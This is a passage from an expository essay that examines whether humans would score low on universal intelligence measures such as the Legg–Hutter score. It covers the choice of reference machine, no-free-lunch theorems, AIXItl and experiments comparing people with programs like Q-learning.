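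Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, measured, for example, by its number of states and symbols. The rules of a Turing machine fit in a table with a row for each state and a column for each symbol, and a machine with chess built in would need a large table. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also said that the ranking of their simple agents did not change much between natural choices of machine.

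The first point is an expectation they didn't prove. The second is plausible for their learners, since each one extended the last, but it gives little reassurance about humans and learning algorithms, which probably have different strengths. Vadinský's finding that the AIQ test was sensitive to its reference machine is also a reason for caution, though it came from tests on programs, not people.

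Another idea is to start from an ordinary machine and accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from it. Another of Leike and Hutter's examples shows why both directions matter. It applies to agents that care only about a fixed number of turns, say 100. Their machine treats the first 100 bits of every program as a secret key and swaps the agent's two buttons on each turn where the key has a 1. All keys are equally likely, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward, and every agent gets the same score. An ordinary machine can imitate this one with a short interpreter, so the problem shows up only in the other direction, where every ordinary program needs 100 extra bits to run on the strange machine.

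Limiting the length of interpreters would rule out some of the worst cases. With the dogmatic prior, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits if the threshold for abandoning the policy is 0.01. In the other direction, however, Leike and Hutter's interpreter contains a description of the policy. This description is short if the policy is "always press left", but presumably enormous if it is a person's responses to every possible history. A strict limit would therefore exclude their machine for making AIXI imitate a particular human.

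The two environments with twenty button presses would be harder to exclude. Either can be described in little more than the twenty bits of the sequence, and giving it 99 per cent of the weight adds only about seven bits to every ordinary program. Even a limit of six bits would let weights change by a factor of 64, more than enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case. Leike and Hutter also point out that the method only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine from which to measure.

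Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without choosing a starting point. According to Leike and Hutter, he treated one machine as more likely to simulate another if the interpreter it needed was short. One can picture moving at random between machines, favouring moves that need short interpreters. If the proportion of time spent at each machine settled, the machines with the largest shares would have a claim to be natural. Müller found that no such stable distribution exists.

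None of this shows that people would do well on the machines programmers use. It would be reasonable evidence for the low-score claim if people scored lower than some algorithm on many small, ordinary languages designed for unrelated purposes. The claim would then be about a family of languages, and its supporters would need to say which languages belong in it.

### Weighting environments by how plausible they are

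Another response is to stop looking for a neutral machine and favour environments that resemble the real world. Hibbard did this after his result about equal weights. He proposed writing environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers. Short programs in such a language tend to respond smoothly, so similar actions usually have similar results, as they often do in the physical world. He acknowledged that this skews the measure towards the world we know and thought that a useful measure had to do so.

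Other researchers tried to include other intelligent beings, which the anytime test leaves out. In early tests, people scored about as well as fairly simple learning programs. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) offers one explanation: environments drawn from a universal distribution almost never require advanced cognitive abilities. It adds that social behaviour took many millions of years to appear on Earth.

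Hernández-Orallo and colleagues responded with the Darwin–Wallace distribution, which fills environments with agents that have been through a kind of natural selection. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) set out the procedure in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*. The first generation has an environment drawn from one universal distribution and several agents drawn from another, so most of the agents are very simple. After the agents interact for a number of steps, each has some chance of dying that depends on the rewards it has received. New agents drawn from the previous generation's distribution replace the dead ones. The environment may also change, but any new one comes from the original distribution. The process repeats with the new population.

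For example, suppose 90 per cent of the agents are poor learners with a 50 per cent chance of dying in each generation, and 10 per cent are good learners with a 10 per cent chance. After one generation, 46 per cent of all agents have died and been replaced. Good learners are now 13.6 per cent of the population, of which survivors account for 9 percentage points and replacements for 4.6. After the second generation, their share is about 18 per cent. An agent tested in later generations will be among more capable agents, so it will need more social intelligence to do well.

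Nobody has run the full procedure as a test, but a simpler experiment shows how much other agents can matter. In *On Measuring Social Intelligence*, also from 2012, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo used nine-cell environments with the Good and Evil objects from the anytime test. Three standard learning programs, each tested alone, approached an average reward of 0.5 after 10,000 turns. When they competed with one another and with an agent that moved at random, none reached 0.02 in the same number of turns. Without the random agent, and with 100,000 turns, two got close to 0.2 and the third reached about 0.1.

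The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the fact that each program keeps a table of the situations it has seen, and the positions of other agents greatly increase the number of possible situations. Part of the fall comes from the rules, because agents that share a cell also share its reward, and an agent can take a reward before the others reach it. The experiment didn't include any people, so it doesn't show that humans would cope better with other agents than these programs did, though one might expect them to. Its opponents were also far simpler than the ones humans evolved with.

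The Darwin–Wallace distribution doesn't remove the original problem either. It needs one reference machine for environments and another for agents. Selection may reduce the influence of the agent machine over many generations, but every new environment still comes from a distribution that depends on the environment machine.

In 2010, Ben Goertzel proposed "pragmatic general intelligence", which makes the choice of weights explicit by measuring an agent's expected success relative to a stated distribution of environments and goals. The distribution could favour situations that an agent on Earth is likely to meet, so a person would not necessarily score much lower for failing at abstract patterns that never come up. But someone has to choose the distribution. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the related difficulty that the environments in any test will always be somewhat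 biased relative to the real one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such weightings can raise the human rank. Suppose a person scores 0.8 in Earth-like environments and 0.1 in all others, while a learning program scores 0.3 everywhere. If Earth-like environments have 1 per cent of the weight, the person's overall score is about 0.11, below the program's 0.3. If they have 90 per cent, the person's score is 0.73. The person overtakes the program once that weight passes about 29 per cent, although neither performs differently in any environment.

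Earth-like environments matter because they are where people and most machines will have to act. But the more weight they get, the less the score reflects performance across all computable environments, which was what made the measure universal. A high human score on a measure weighted this way would also be compatible with the view that humans are specialists, because evolution adapted them to those environments.

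## Would people score low in theory, and would any other agent score high?

Even if everyone agreed on an ordinary reference machine, which would give the Legg–Hutter score a fixed meaning, we would still need a reason to think that people score low on it. Stuart Armstrong offers one in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He writes that we would probably be "pretty hopeless" at predicting the behaviour of a complicated Turing machine picked at random. The scale behind AIXI includes all such machines, so we would probably score very low on it. He grants that people can solve many problems, but only in formats that suit the way humans learn.

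People would probably be hopeless at this task, and every computable environment counts towards the score. But Armstrong's conclusion follows only if complicated machines have enough weight that failing on them lowers the score significantly. If "low" means low compared with other agents, some other agent must also be able to predict the machines that people can't.

In the discussion under his post, Armstrong added that, as far as he could tell, all the non-anthropomorphic measures of intelligence rank humans as "not particularly high". He concluded that humans are poor general intelligences in any objective sense we can measure. He doesn't cite a measurement, name the measures he has in mind, or mention the tests of this kind that researchers had already given a few people by 2014. His claim therefore has no more support than the argument about random machines.

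### How much complicated machines count

The Legg–Hutter score gives more weight to simple environments, which weakens Armstrong's argument. If a prior had exactly one environment at each program length, the environment with a *k*-bit program would have weight 2^(−*k*), and the weights would add up to 1. An agent that did perfectly in the ten simplest environments and earned nothing in the rest would lose at most 2^(−11) + 2^(−12) + …, which comes to 2^(−10), or just under 0.001, so it would still score more than 0.999.

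Real reference machines have many environments at each length, so the combined weight of the long ones shrinks more slowly. Suppose there are about nine environments with 10-bit programs, about 2,500 with 20-bit programs, and in general about 2^*k*/(*k*(*k* + 1)) with *k*-bit programs. Each still has weight 2^(−*k*), so the *k*-bit ones together have weight of about 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)). An agent that fails at everything beyond ten bits now loses up to 1/11 of the total weight, or about 9 per cent. To cut the loss to 0.001, it would have to succeed in environments with programs of up to about 1,000 bits.

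Nobody can compute the true scores, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. If Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are right that the sixteen or so simplest environments carry about 95 per cent of the weight, an agent that failed in all the others would lose only about 5 per cent of the possible score. People would score very low only if they also did badly in fairly simple environments, and Legg and Hutter expected them to do well in the simplest ones.

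Some complicated machines are easy to predict. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* describes a sequence that starts with a long random string and continues with zeros forever. A predictor that always guesses zero makes no mistakes after the random string ends.

A simple environment can also be hard, since some short programs produce sequences that look random. Legg and Hutter suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, and they point out that their weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A person who fails in a simple environment therefore loses its full weight, however hard it was. The preference for simplicity weakens Armstrong's argument but doesn't show that people would score high.

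### What limited computing power rules out

In reply to Armstrong, one reader, almost certainly the computer engineer Wei Dai, argued that evolution had produced as good a general intelligence as anyone could reasonably expect, because nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. GreaterWrong's copy of the discussion doesn't show commenters' names, but a note that Armstrong added to *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* credits Dai with an evolutionary argument that fits this exchange. Armstrong answered that evolution had not produced a satisfactory general intelligence "in the AIXI form". That is true, but nothing else could produce one either, because AIXI needs infinite computing power.

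A cipher shows why computing power matters. Suppose an environment encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret 128-bit key, and rewards the agent for guessing each binary digit of the result. The environment's program needs only the instructions for the cipher and the key. After a few hundred digits, almost certainly only one key fits what AIXI has seen, so it predicts every later digit correctly. An agent that has to try the keys one at a time would need about five billion billion years on average, even at a trillion keys a second. Unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher, people, apes and supercomputers will all do no better than chance.

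Dai had come across the same difficulty years earlier. In an email to a discussion list, Dai (2000) quoted a correspondent who said that some universal priors give real weight to universes that only look random. The pattern in such a universe may be hard or impossible to detect because computing it takes too long.

Legg proves that every computable predictor, even with unlimited computing time, fails completely on some computable sequence. To construct the sequence, you run the predictor, see which digit it expects next and write down the opposite one. Then you show it that digit and repeat. The predictor gets every digit wrong, however long it watches. If it guesses randomly, you write down whichever digit it is less likely to guess, and it does no better than a coin toss.

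The program for this sequence consists of the predictor's program plus an instruction to reverse its answers, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor's program. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must therefore have a program of roughly *n* bits or more. Legg also shows that a predictor that can learn all of those sequences exists with a program of about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits, though it may be extremely slow. When *n* is a million, the extra term is only about 40 bits.

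If a computer program could imitate a person's predictions, there is a sequence on which that person would always fail. But the program for a human brain is presumably enormous, and the program for the sequence could be just as long, in which case the failure would barely lower the person's score. A learning algorithm of 1,000 bits is guaranteed to fail on a sequence whose program is roughly 1,000 bits long, and that sequence has far more weight in the score, though still very little. Legg's theorem gives no reason to rank people below simple algorithms. If anything, it shows that a very powerful predictor has to be complicated, as the brain is, though being complicated doesn't make the brain a powerful predictor.

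### Low compared with what?

Even random behaviour earns some reward, so a score has to be compared with chance as well as with AIXI's maximum. Leike considers it natural to choose a "symmetric" prior that gives the random agent a score of 1/2. Similarly, the AIQ test gives the random agent a score of zero by reversing the signs of the rewards in about half of its environments.

Suppose that on such a scale AIXI scores 0.95 and a person scores 0.6, which is only 0.1 above chance out of a possible 0.45. If the best program anyone could run scores 0.62, people score low compared with the maximum but close to the best that is feasible. If that program scores 0.85, people score low by both standards. Armstrong compares people only with an agent that can predict anything computable, so the argument is compatible with either case.

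People would score below another feasible agent only if that agent could handle environments that people can't, and those environments carried substantial weight. Failing in complicated environments isn't enough to put people behind, because they lose little if those environments have little weight, and every other feasible agent loses just as much if none of them can predict those environments either.

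Such environments certainly exist. Suppose a sequence repeats the same random block of 200 binary digits. Legg notes that one simple predictor can learn every repeating sequence, however complex the block. A short program that stores everything it has seen would soon predict this sequence perfectly, but a person without pen and paper would have great difficulty. Armstrong thought that people with computers were closer to general intelligence than people on their own, and in this case a notebook would be enough for a person to predict the sequence.

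Programs also fail to learn some patterns. Legg describes the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which compresses data by looking for repeated strings, as a powerful general predictor that can learn some complex sequences but not others. People may well notice patterns that it misses. How people rank against such a program depends on how much weight the definition gives to the patterns that only one of them can learn, and nobody has worked that out.

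Legg and Hutter thought it conceivable that a theorem could limit all computable agents to low scores, though they knew of no such theorem. They added that if someone proved an upper limit for feasible machines and humans scored above it, human behaviour would have to include something no computer could reproduce.

Leike and Hutter later proved that some computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's maximum score, so no fixed limit below that score can apply to all computable agents. For example, a program could contain a vast table of AIXI's moves for every possible history up to some very late turn, even though no program could work out what belongs in the table. The Legg–Hutter score ignores the resources an agent uses, so this program would count as highly intelligent. But no such table would fit in the physical universe, so the theorem doesn't establish how high a feasible agent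 can score.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people go further and argue that general intelligence is impossible for any agent. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which can be illustrated with three boxes in a row. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements, from 000 to 111. You open one box at a time, looking for a 1.

Whichever order you choose, the first box you open contains a 1 in four of the eight arrangements. In two of the other four, the second box contains a 1, and in one of the remaining two, the third does. You therefore find a 1 with the first box in four arrangements, within two boxes in six and within three in seven. Using what you have seen to choose the next box doesn't help. If the left box contains a 0, the possibilities are 000, 001, 010 and 011, and the middle and right boxes each contain a 1 in two of them.

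David Wolpert and William Macready proved that the same thing happens with any finite number of boxes and possible values, as long as a search never opens the same box twice and every arrangement has the same weight. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that, as a result, a method that climbs towards higher values takes just as long on average to find the highest one as a method that heads downhill.

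Under the theorem, a person, AIXI and a random search all have the same average with equal weights, so people don't rank below any other agent. If failing to beat random search made people narrow, every possible intelligence would be narrow too, and the word would no longer distinguish one agent from another.

A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. For yes/no questions, it means that every learner gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average when all possible rules have equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that people often cite the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that research should concentrate on specific domains.

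*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives an example using rules that assign yes or no to each of the 128 possible seven-bit strings. There are 2^128 such rules. On average over all of them, a neural network does no better than chance on strings it hasn't seen. It does beat chance on the simpler rules, as does a basic learner that considers only rules up to a certain complexity. By the theorem, both learners must do worse than chance on average over the remaining rules, but only slightly, because there are so many of them.

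### What changes when simple patterns count for more

In the example with the boxes, we can make simple arrangements more likely by counting runs, which are stretches of the same digit. The arrangement 000 has one run, 001 has two and 010 has three. We use the number of runs, *r*, as a rough substitute for program length and give each arrangement a weight of 2^(−*r*). If you open the left box and find a 0, the remaining weights are 1/2 for 000, 1/4 each for 001 and 011, and 1/8 for 010.

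The right box contains a 1 in 001 and 011, which have a combined weight of 0.5. The middle box contains a 1 in 011 and 010, which have a combined weight of 0.375. Dividing by the total of 1.125 gives probabilities of about 44 per cent for the right box and 33 per cent for the middle one. The right box is the better one to open next, because the middle box is more likely to match the left box. Over the whole search, opening the two end boxes finds a 1 about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the left box followed by the middle one.

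With equal weights, both orders succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Structure has made some ways of searching better than others, which is all that "free lunch" means, though it hasn't made the search easier here. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint found that the free lunch disappears exactly when every two arrangements that contain the same values in a different order have the same weight. Counting runs breaks this condition, because 001 and 010 both contain one 1 but have weights of 1/4 and 1/8.

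The Legg–Hutter score also uses unequal weights, so the standard theorem doesn't apply to it. Legg and Hutter made this reply to Bruce Edmonds, who had argued that the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, go further and call the assumption that all observations are equally possible "misguided" for any real situation. They argue that it would make general learning futile, and experience shows that it isn't. That is a good reason to reject equal weights, but it doesn't show that a universal prior has the right ones. The real world could have far more structure than a universal prior implies, or different structure.

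Armstrong also considered these theorems uninteresting, because we only need intelligences that perform well in most environments, not all. His argument works only if "most" means most of the weight, and the weight favours environments with a pattern. If "most" means more than half of all arrangements, no agent can do well in most of them, because the vast majority are close to random.

### How large is the free lunch?

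Everitt and colleagues investigated how much an agent can gain when the weights come from a universal prior. The agent's task is to find the highest value of an unknown function in as few tries as possible. One example is searching for the drug mixture that gives patients the best chance of recovery, where every trial is expensive.

They first prove that there is a free lunch whenever there are enough options. Suppose a long row of boxes has a 1 in just one of them. If the 1 is in the first box, a short program can describe the arrangement, however long the row is. But with a million boxes, at least one position needs a program of about 19 bits or more. With enough boxes, the first box is therefore a better guess than some of the others.

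The gain is limited, however. Under a universal prior, the average number of tries grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever method a searcher uses, even one that no computer could carry out. By comparison, a method that could rule out half the remaining options with each try would need only about 20 tries for a million options and about 30 for a billion.

Some functions are simple but hard to search. If a single 1 is equally likely to be in any of a million boxes, finding it takes half a million tries on average, and the zeros along the way give no clues. Describing the arrangement takes only about 20 bits for the position, plus a fixed number of bits to specify that every other box holds 0, whereas a typical random arrangement takes about a million bits. A universal prior therefore gives these "needle-in-a-haystack" functions at least a fixed share of the weight, however many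 boxes there are. If that share were one in a thousand, the average over all functions would be at least 500 tries for a million boxes and at least 500,000 for a billion.

The true share may be much smaller. In a related proof, the researchers construct the worst function for a given searcher, much as Legg does for predictors. If the searcher's program is 100 bits long, the resulting minimum is on the order of 2^(−100) times the number of options, which is less than one try until there are about 2^100 options. The researchers describe the result as mainly of theoretical importance but warn that different methods might perform very differently.

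This work shows that even the ideal searcher for this prior must use a number of tries proportional to the number of options. It doesn't show that people are close to the best possible searcher, because the theorem is consistent with a program that needs a thousand times fewer tries than a person, however many options there are. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with predicting sequences, where methods based on the universal prior are, in a certain sense, theoretically optimal. A person might therefore be further from the ideal at prediction than at search, or the other way round, and one overall score wouldn't show the difference.

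### Does AIXItl beat the human brain?

AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI with limits on computing time (*t*) and program length (*l*). Its proven performance guarantee is much too limited to support some people's claim that it is provably better than the human brain at solving problems in general, and that the brain must therefore be a narrow intelligence.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes how AIXItl chooses its actions. Each program it considers must propose an action on every turn and estimate how much reward the program will get. Before AIXItl starts, it searches through all proofs of a certain length and keeps a program only if one of them proves that the program's estimate will never exceed its true expected reward under the universal prior. It also discards programs longer than *l* bits. On each turn, it runs the remaining programs for up to *t* steps each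 and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

For example, suppose one program proposes going left and estimates a reward of 0.3, while another proposes going right and estimates 0.5. AIXItl goes right. A third program's proposal might really lead to 0.8, but if the program can't prove that it will get more than 0.1, AIXItl ignores it.

Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as "effectively intelligent" as any program that meets these conditions. By his definition, this means AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as the other program's, so the theorem is about estimates rather than rewards.

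A human brain doesn't come with a proof that its expectations are never too high, and people are often too optimistic. If a program imitated a person but always gave an estimate of zero, the proof would be easy, because rewards are never negative in this setting. But then the theorem only guarantees that AIXItl's own estimate is at least zero, which is no evidence that it would do better than the person. Hutter acknowledges the general problem that some programs may quickly find good actions but take far too long to justify them with a high estimate. He doubts that finding a good action and justifying it can be completely separate, but accepts that the justification might not translate into the kind of estimate AIXItl needs.

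AIXItl also uses far more computing time than its rivals. Each rival gets *t* steps a turn, while AIXItl needs about 2^*l* times as many because it runs so many programs. Even if a program of only 1,000 bits could imitate a brain, the factor would be about 10^301, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The search for proofs at the start would take even longer. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare.

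A fairer comparison would be with an agent that has the same computing time as the brain. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early account of AIXI, Hutter writes that the best result imaginable would be an agent that uses at most *t* steps and is at least as intelligent as every other program with the same limit, but he warns that such an agent may not exist.

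AIXItl isn't the best possible computable agent either. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes a family of agents called UCAI that has no fixed limit on program length and covers a wider class of environments. "More powerful" here means the agents can model a wider range of environments, not that they score higher on a test. Still, if being less powerful than another agent were enough to make the brain narrow, AIXItl might be narrow too.

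An agent that earns reward in more environments can still have a lower score. In the toy case with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, an agent that earns 0.3 in all three environments scores about 0.26, while an agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.45.

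## How have people done on tests built from universal measures?

People have taken at least two tests derived from universal measures. In the C-test, they continued letter sequences, and in a simplified version of the anytime test, they moved around small artificial worlds. On both tests, a simple computer program did about as well as people or slightly better. Either people are unremarkable learners when they can't use what they already know, or the tests don't measure intelligence.

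### The C-test and IQ

The designers of the C-test used sequences with complexities from 7 to 14. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that sequences below 7 looked trivial, while those above 14 were really challenging, at least to them. The test-takers also took some IQ tests, and their scores on the two correlated strongly.

The result was encouraging because a test whose difficulty was defined mathematically still ranked people in much the same order as IQ tests do. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo admit that the experiment was amateur, and they point out that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. The correlation also doesn't show how high people scored, since it would have been the same if everyone had answered three fewer questions correctly.

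The upper limit of 14 is slightly better evidence on that point. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe complexity as roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the sequence. Programs can have millions of instructions, so the designers ran into difficulty near the bottom of the scale. However, this was their impression, not a measurement, and a universal prior favours the bottom of the scale. It would also help to know how far up the scale other agents can get.

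### A program that took twelve IQ tests

The undergraduate's program from 2003 is one such agent. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe list its scores on twelve IQ tests, which averaged 96.27, a little below the human average of about 100. The program averaged about 106 on the eight tests that came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and about 78 on the other four, where it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59. It did well on tests that emphasised mathematics and patterns and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge, so its overall average depends heavily on which tests the researchers chose.

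Someone also had to retype most of the questions in a form the program could read. One type of question gives "wi..nt" and asks for two letters that complete the first word and begin the second, such as "re" for "wire" and "rent". The program could attempt this only if a person entered it as "2-wi-nt". A small change in the wording of a question could also make the program fail.

Even so, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program can score slightly better than people on C-tests, and it solved some of the more complex sequences. This is less surprising given that Sanghi and Dowe had written much of the program to complete sequences, which is all a C-test involves.

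The result does show that a question can measure differences between people without distinguishing people from machines. People's scores on sequence questions correlate closely with the g factor, but a short program can answer many of the questions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo contrast them with the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. People can read those letters without thinking, so the task probably has little to do with g, yet it was hard for machines at the time.

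### Twenty people in seven small worlds

A test that requires the agent to explore and act should be harder to pass with a few special-purpose rules. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave such a test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action leads to in each situation, and updates it after every turn. The people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

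Each test consisted of seven worlds, ranging in size from three cells to nine. One action always meant staying put, and the others led from each cell to randomly chosen cells. The worlds contained Good and Evil, the two moving objects from the anytime test. Players received a positive reward for landing in Good's cell and a negative one for landing in Evil's. The screen didn't show which was which, so players had to find out.

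Good and Evil repeated the same list of moves, starting from different cells. Suppose three cells form a ring, the list is "move on, move on, stay", and Evil starts one cell ahead of Good. Suppose also that the player scores 1 for meeting Good and −1 for meeting Evil. All three move at the same time, so the player has to predict where Good will go. Someone who has learnt the list can meet Good on every turn, for an average of 1. Someone who has noticed only that Good usually moves on will always go to the cell after Good's, meeting Good on two turns out of three and Evil on the third, for an average of 1/3. A player who moves at random averages 0.

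In the experiment, the lists were random and contained, on average, as many moves as the world had cells. Players had 20 turns in the three-cell world and ten more for each extra cell, for a total of 350. The researchers estimated that each turn would take four seconds, so a person would need a little over 20 minutes.

The researchers tried to remove anything that would give people a head start. The symbols had no obvious meaning, so Evil, for example, was not shown as a skull and crossbones. The cells were connected at random, unlike in an ordinary grid, where humans and many other animals can use their built-in sense of direction. To keep people from losing points by misreading the screen, the researchers showed them the whole world, used thick borders to mark the cells they could reach, and displayed rewards as green or red arrows.

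Each person played a different set of seven worlds, and Q-learning played the same 20 sets. People averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150) and Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122). The difference was not statistically significant (F = 0.461, p = 0.506). If people and Q-learning were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Both averaged around 0.2 to 0.3 whatever the number of cells.

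The number of cells is a poor measure of a world's complexity, so the researchers also compressed each list of moves with a standard program and used the compressed length. One list of 26 moves shrank to a length of 19. Both people and Q-learning tended to earn less when the lists were more complex. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning, so complexity accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in people's rewards and 20 per cent in Q-learning's.

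When the researchers analysed each world size separately, the correlation was significant for Q-learning in all seven sizes, but for people only in the worlds with three and six cells. They suggest this may be because people remembered earlier worlds, whereas Q-learning started afresh in each one, but they would need more data to be sure.

### How much can 20 people show?

Q-learning's lead of 0.022 wasn't significant, but it may still be real. F is the square of the ratio between the lead and its standard error, so an F of 0.461 implies a standard error of about 0.032 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.09. The true human average in such worlds could therefore be about a third lower than Q-learning's or nearly a fifth higher. The experiment is strong evidence against a large human lead, at least for people like these in a 20-minute test, but it doesn't show that humans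 and Q-learning are equal.

The test was also noisy. Q-learning was the same algorithm every time, so the standard deviation of its scores must have come from luck and differences between the worlds. If these affected people's scores about as much, only about a third of the variance in the human scores came from differences between people. A few hundred turns may not be enough to tell a good learner from a mediocre one.

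The figure of 0.237 is also not an estimate of the human Legg–Hutter score. Each set contained one world of each of seven sizes, and all seven counted equally. The Legg–Hutter score would give more weight to the simpler worlds and include infinitely many environments that look nothing like these.

### Ordinary learners, or a poor test?

Taken at face value, the result suggests that people are ordinary learners once an experimenter removes what they already know. People found some of the patterns in the most complex worlds very difficult, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues weren't sure that people would cope well with harder ones. A longer test might help Q-learning more than people, since it needs many turns to fill in its table. Learning programs later approached an average of 0.5 in similar worlds, about twice what people or Q-learning scored here, but they had 10,000 turns. Insa-Cabrera and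 colleagues didn't think the worlds were biased against people and said one could argue that they were biased in people's favor.

However, they didn't remove prior knowledge equally from both sides. They had tuned two of Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 turns. That comes to four billion turns in similar worlds, while each person had 350. They set one of the two, the discount factor, to 0.35, which makes a reward three turns further away count for only about 4 per cent as much. Such a low value presumably suits small worlds, where Good is never far away. The tuning therefore gave Q-learning some prior information about the kind of world it would be tested in, although it fixed only two numbers and the algorithm still had to learn each world from scratch.

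Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought a test that scored it level with people must be failing to measure the real difference between them. They had planned to judge the test this way. One aim of Insa Cabrera's master's thesis for the same project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), was to check whether the measured difference between people and algorithms matched the expected one.

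Judging a test by whether it gives the expected result is reasonable when we already know the answer. We would distrust a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and steam because we have other ways of knowing that steam is hotter. But the question here is whether people are much better than simple algorithms at learning arbitrary environments. If researchers reject every test on which people don't score well above the algorithms, no test can support the claim that people score low.

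Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, who both worked on the experiment, see a similar danger with IQ tests. Someone could collect questions that people pass and machines fail, and replace them whenever machines catch up. They argue that such a test would only tell people and machines apart, as distorted-letter tests do, and would have no particular connection with intelligence.

The case against the test therefore has to rest on faults that one could identify without knowing the scores, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues name several. In the original design, Good and Evil could behave in any way a computer program can express, but in the experiment they only repeated fixed lists and never reacted to the player. The compressed length of a list was a very rough measure of complexity. Most importantly, a universal distribution makes simple patterns very likely and leaves no room for rich interaction, even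 in environments with high Kolmogorov complexity. The researchers wanted a distribution that gave more weight to social abilities and to building up knowledge.

The original design for Good and Evil probably wouldn't have solved the problem. In a 2012 paper on social intelligence, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note that a universal distribution would still make most of the programs controlling Good and Evil very unsophisticated.

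*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, gives more reasons why people didn't do better. The worlds had no random noise, and they were small enough for Q-learning to represent in its table with some success. If Good and Evil can't share a cell, there are only 18 possible arrangements of the player, Good and Evil in a three-cell world and 648 in a nine-cell world. Q-learning had only 80 turns in the nine-cell world, so it could have met at most about an eighth of those 648. But Good and Evil kept repeating the same moves, so many arrangements would have come up repeatedly. In an ordinary kitchen, a table with a separate entry for every arrangement of objects would be useless, because exactly the same arrangement would almost never recur.

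The worlds were also independent. Although people could remember what had happened in the previous world, its connections and list of moves were useless in the next one. This matters because people are supposed to be much better than simple algorithms at applying old knowledge to new problems. However, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues warn that a test that gave more credit for this skill could turn into something like a television quiz, which covers many subjects but may require little ability to learn or adapt.

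These criticisms affect the low-score claim differently. The tuned settings, the fixed lists and the crude measure of complexity are faults in the experiment, and fixing them might change the result. But if the universal distribution itself leaves little room for accumulated knowledge, a test that does the same represents a universal measure accurately. In that case, the result is some evidence that people wouldn't stand out on such a measure, even if it is poor evidence about their intelligence. Someone who rejects the test for this reason should also question using the Legg–Hutter score to show that people aren't generally intelligent.

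People were also compared with a different program in each test. Sanghi and Dowe's program can't explore a world of cells, and Q-learning has no useful entry in its table for a letter sequence it has never seen. People, by contrast, took both kinds of test. A universal measure would average each agent's score over all the tasks, so either program could match people on its own test and still score well below them overall.

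### What happened next

The project's test failed to put people and programs on the same scale, but it worked better on one kind of agent at a time. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report that when they tested Q-learning separately, its rewards fell as the theoretical difficulty rose. They also found reasonable differences between its results and those of simpler programs, such as one that acted at random.

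After the first experiment, the researchers hoped to compare more kinds of agent, including children, apes and the AIXI approximation that Legg and Veness used. The project ended in December 2011. On its web page, anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the team describes only one paper, the one with 20 participants, as a comparison between humans and an AI agent.

SuperARC, the 2026 test for AI models, has no human entry in its main results table. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues mention an earlier study that applied the same complexity estimates to people. It found that people were best at producing and recognising random-looking sequences at age 25 and got worse later. But this only compares people with one another, as an IQ score does. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend more experiments on how well people predict sequences.

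Without human scores, it is hard to know how bad the models' scores are. The main score is for writing formulas that reproduce sequences of zeros and ones, with full credit only for formulas that capture a pattern. A model that just lists the positions of the ones can get at most a tenth of the credit, and one that copies out the sequence can get at most a hundredth. The score also depends on how well the formulas compress the sequences. The highest-scoring model, ChatGPT-4.5, got every sequence right by listing positions and scored 0.042 out of 1. Several others copied out every sequence and scored between 0.007 and 0.008. A person who copied out every sequence could not score above 0.01, and one who tried to find real patterns and failed every time would score 0.

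ChatGPT-5 and several other newer models scored 0 because all their formulas were wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models can get worse at this kind of reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. By contrast, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted their test when it produced an equally unexpected ranking.

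## How well do people optimise unfamiliar objectives with many variables?

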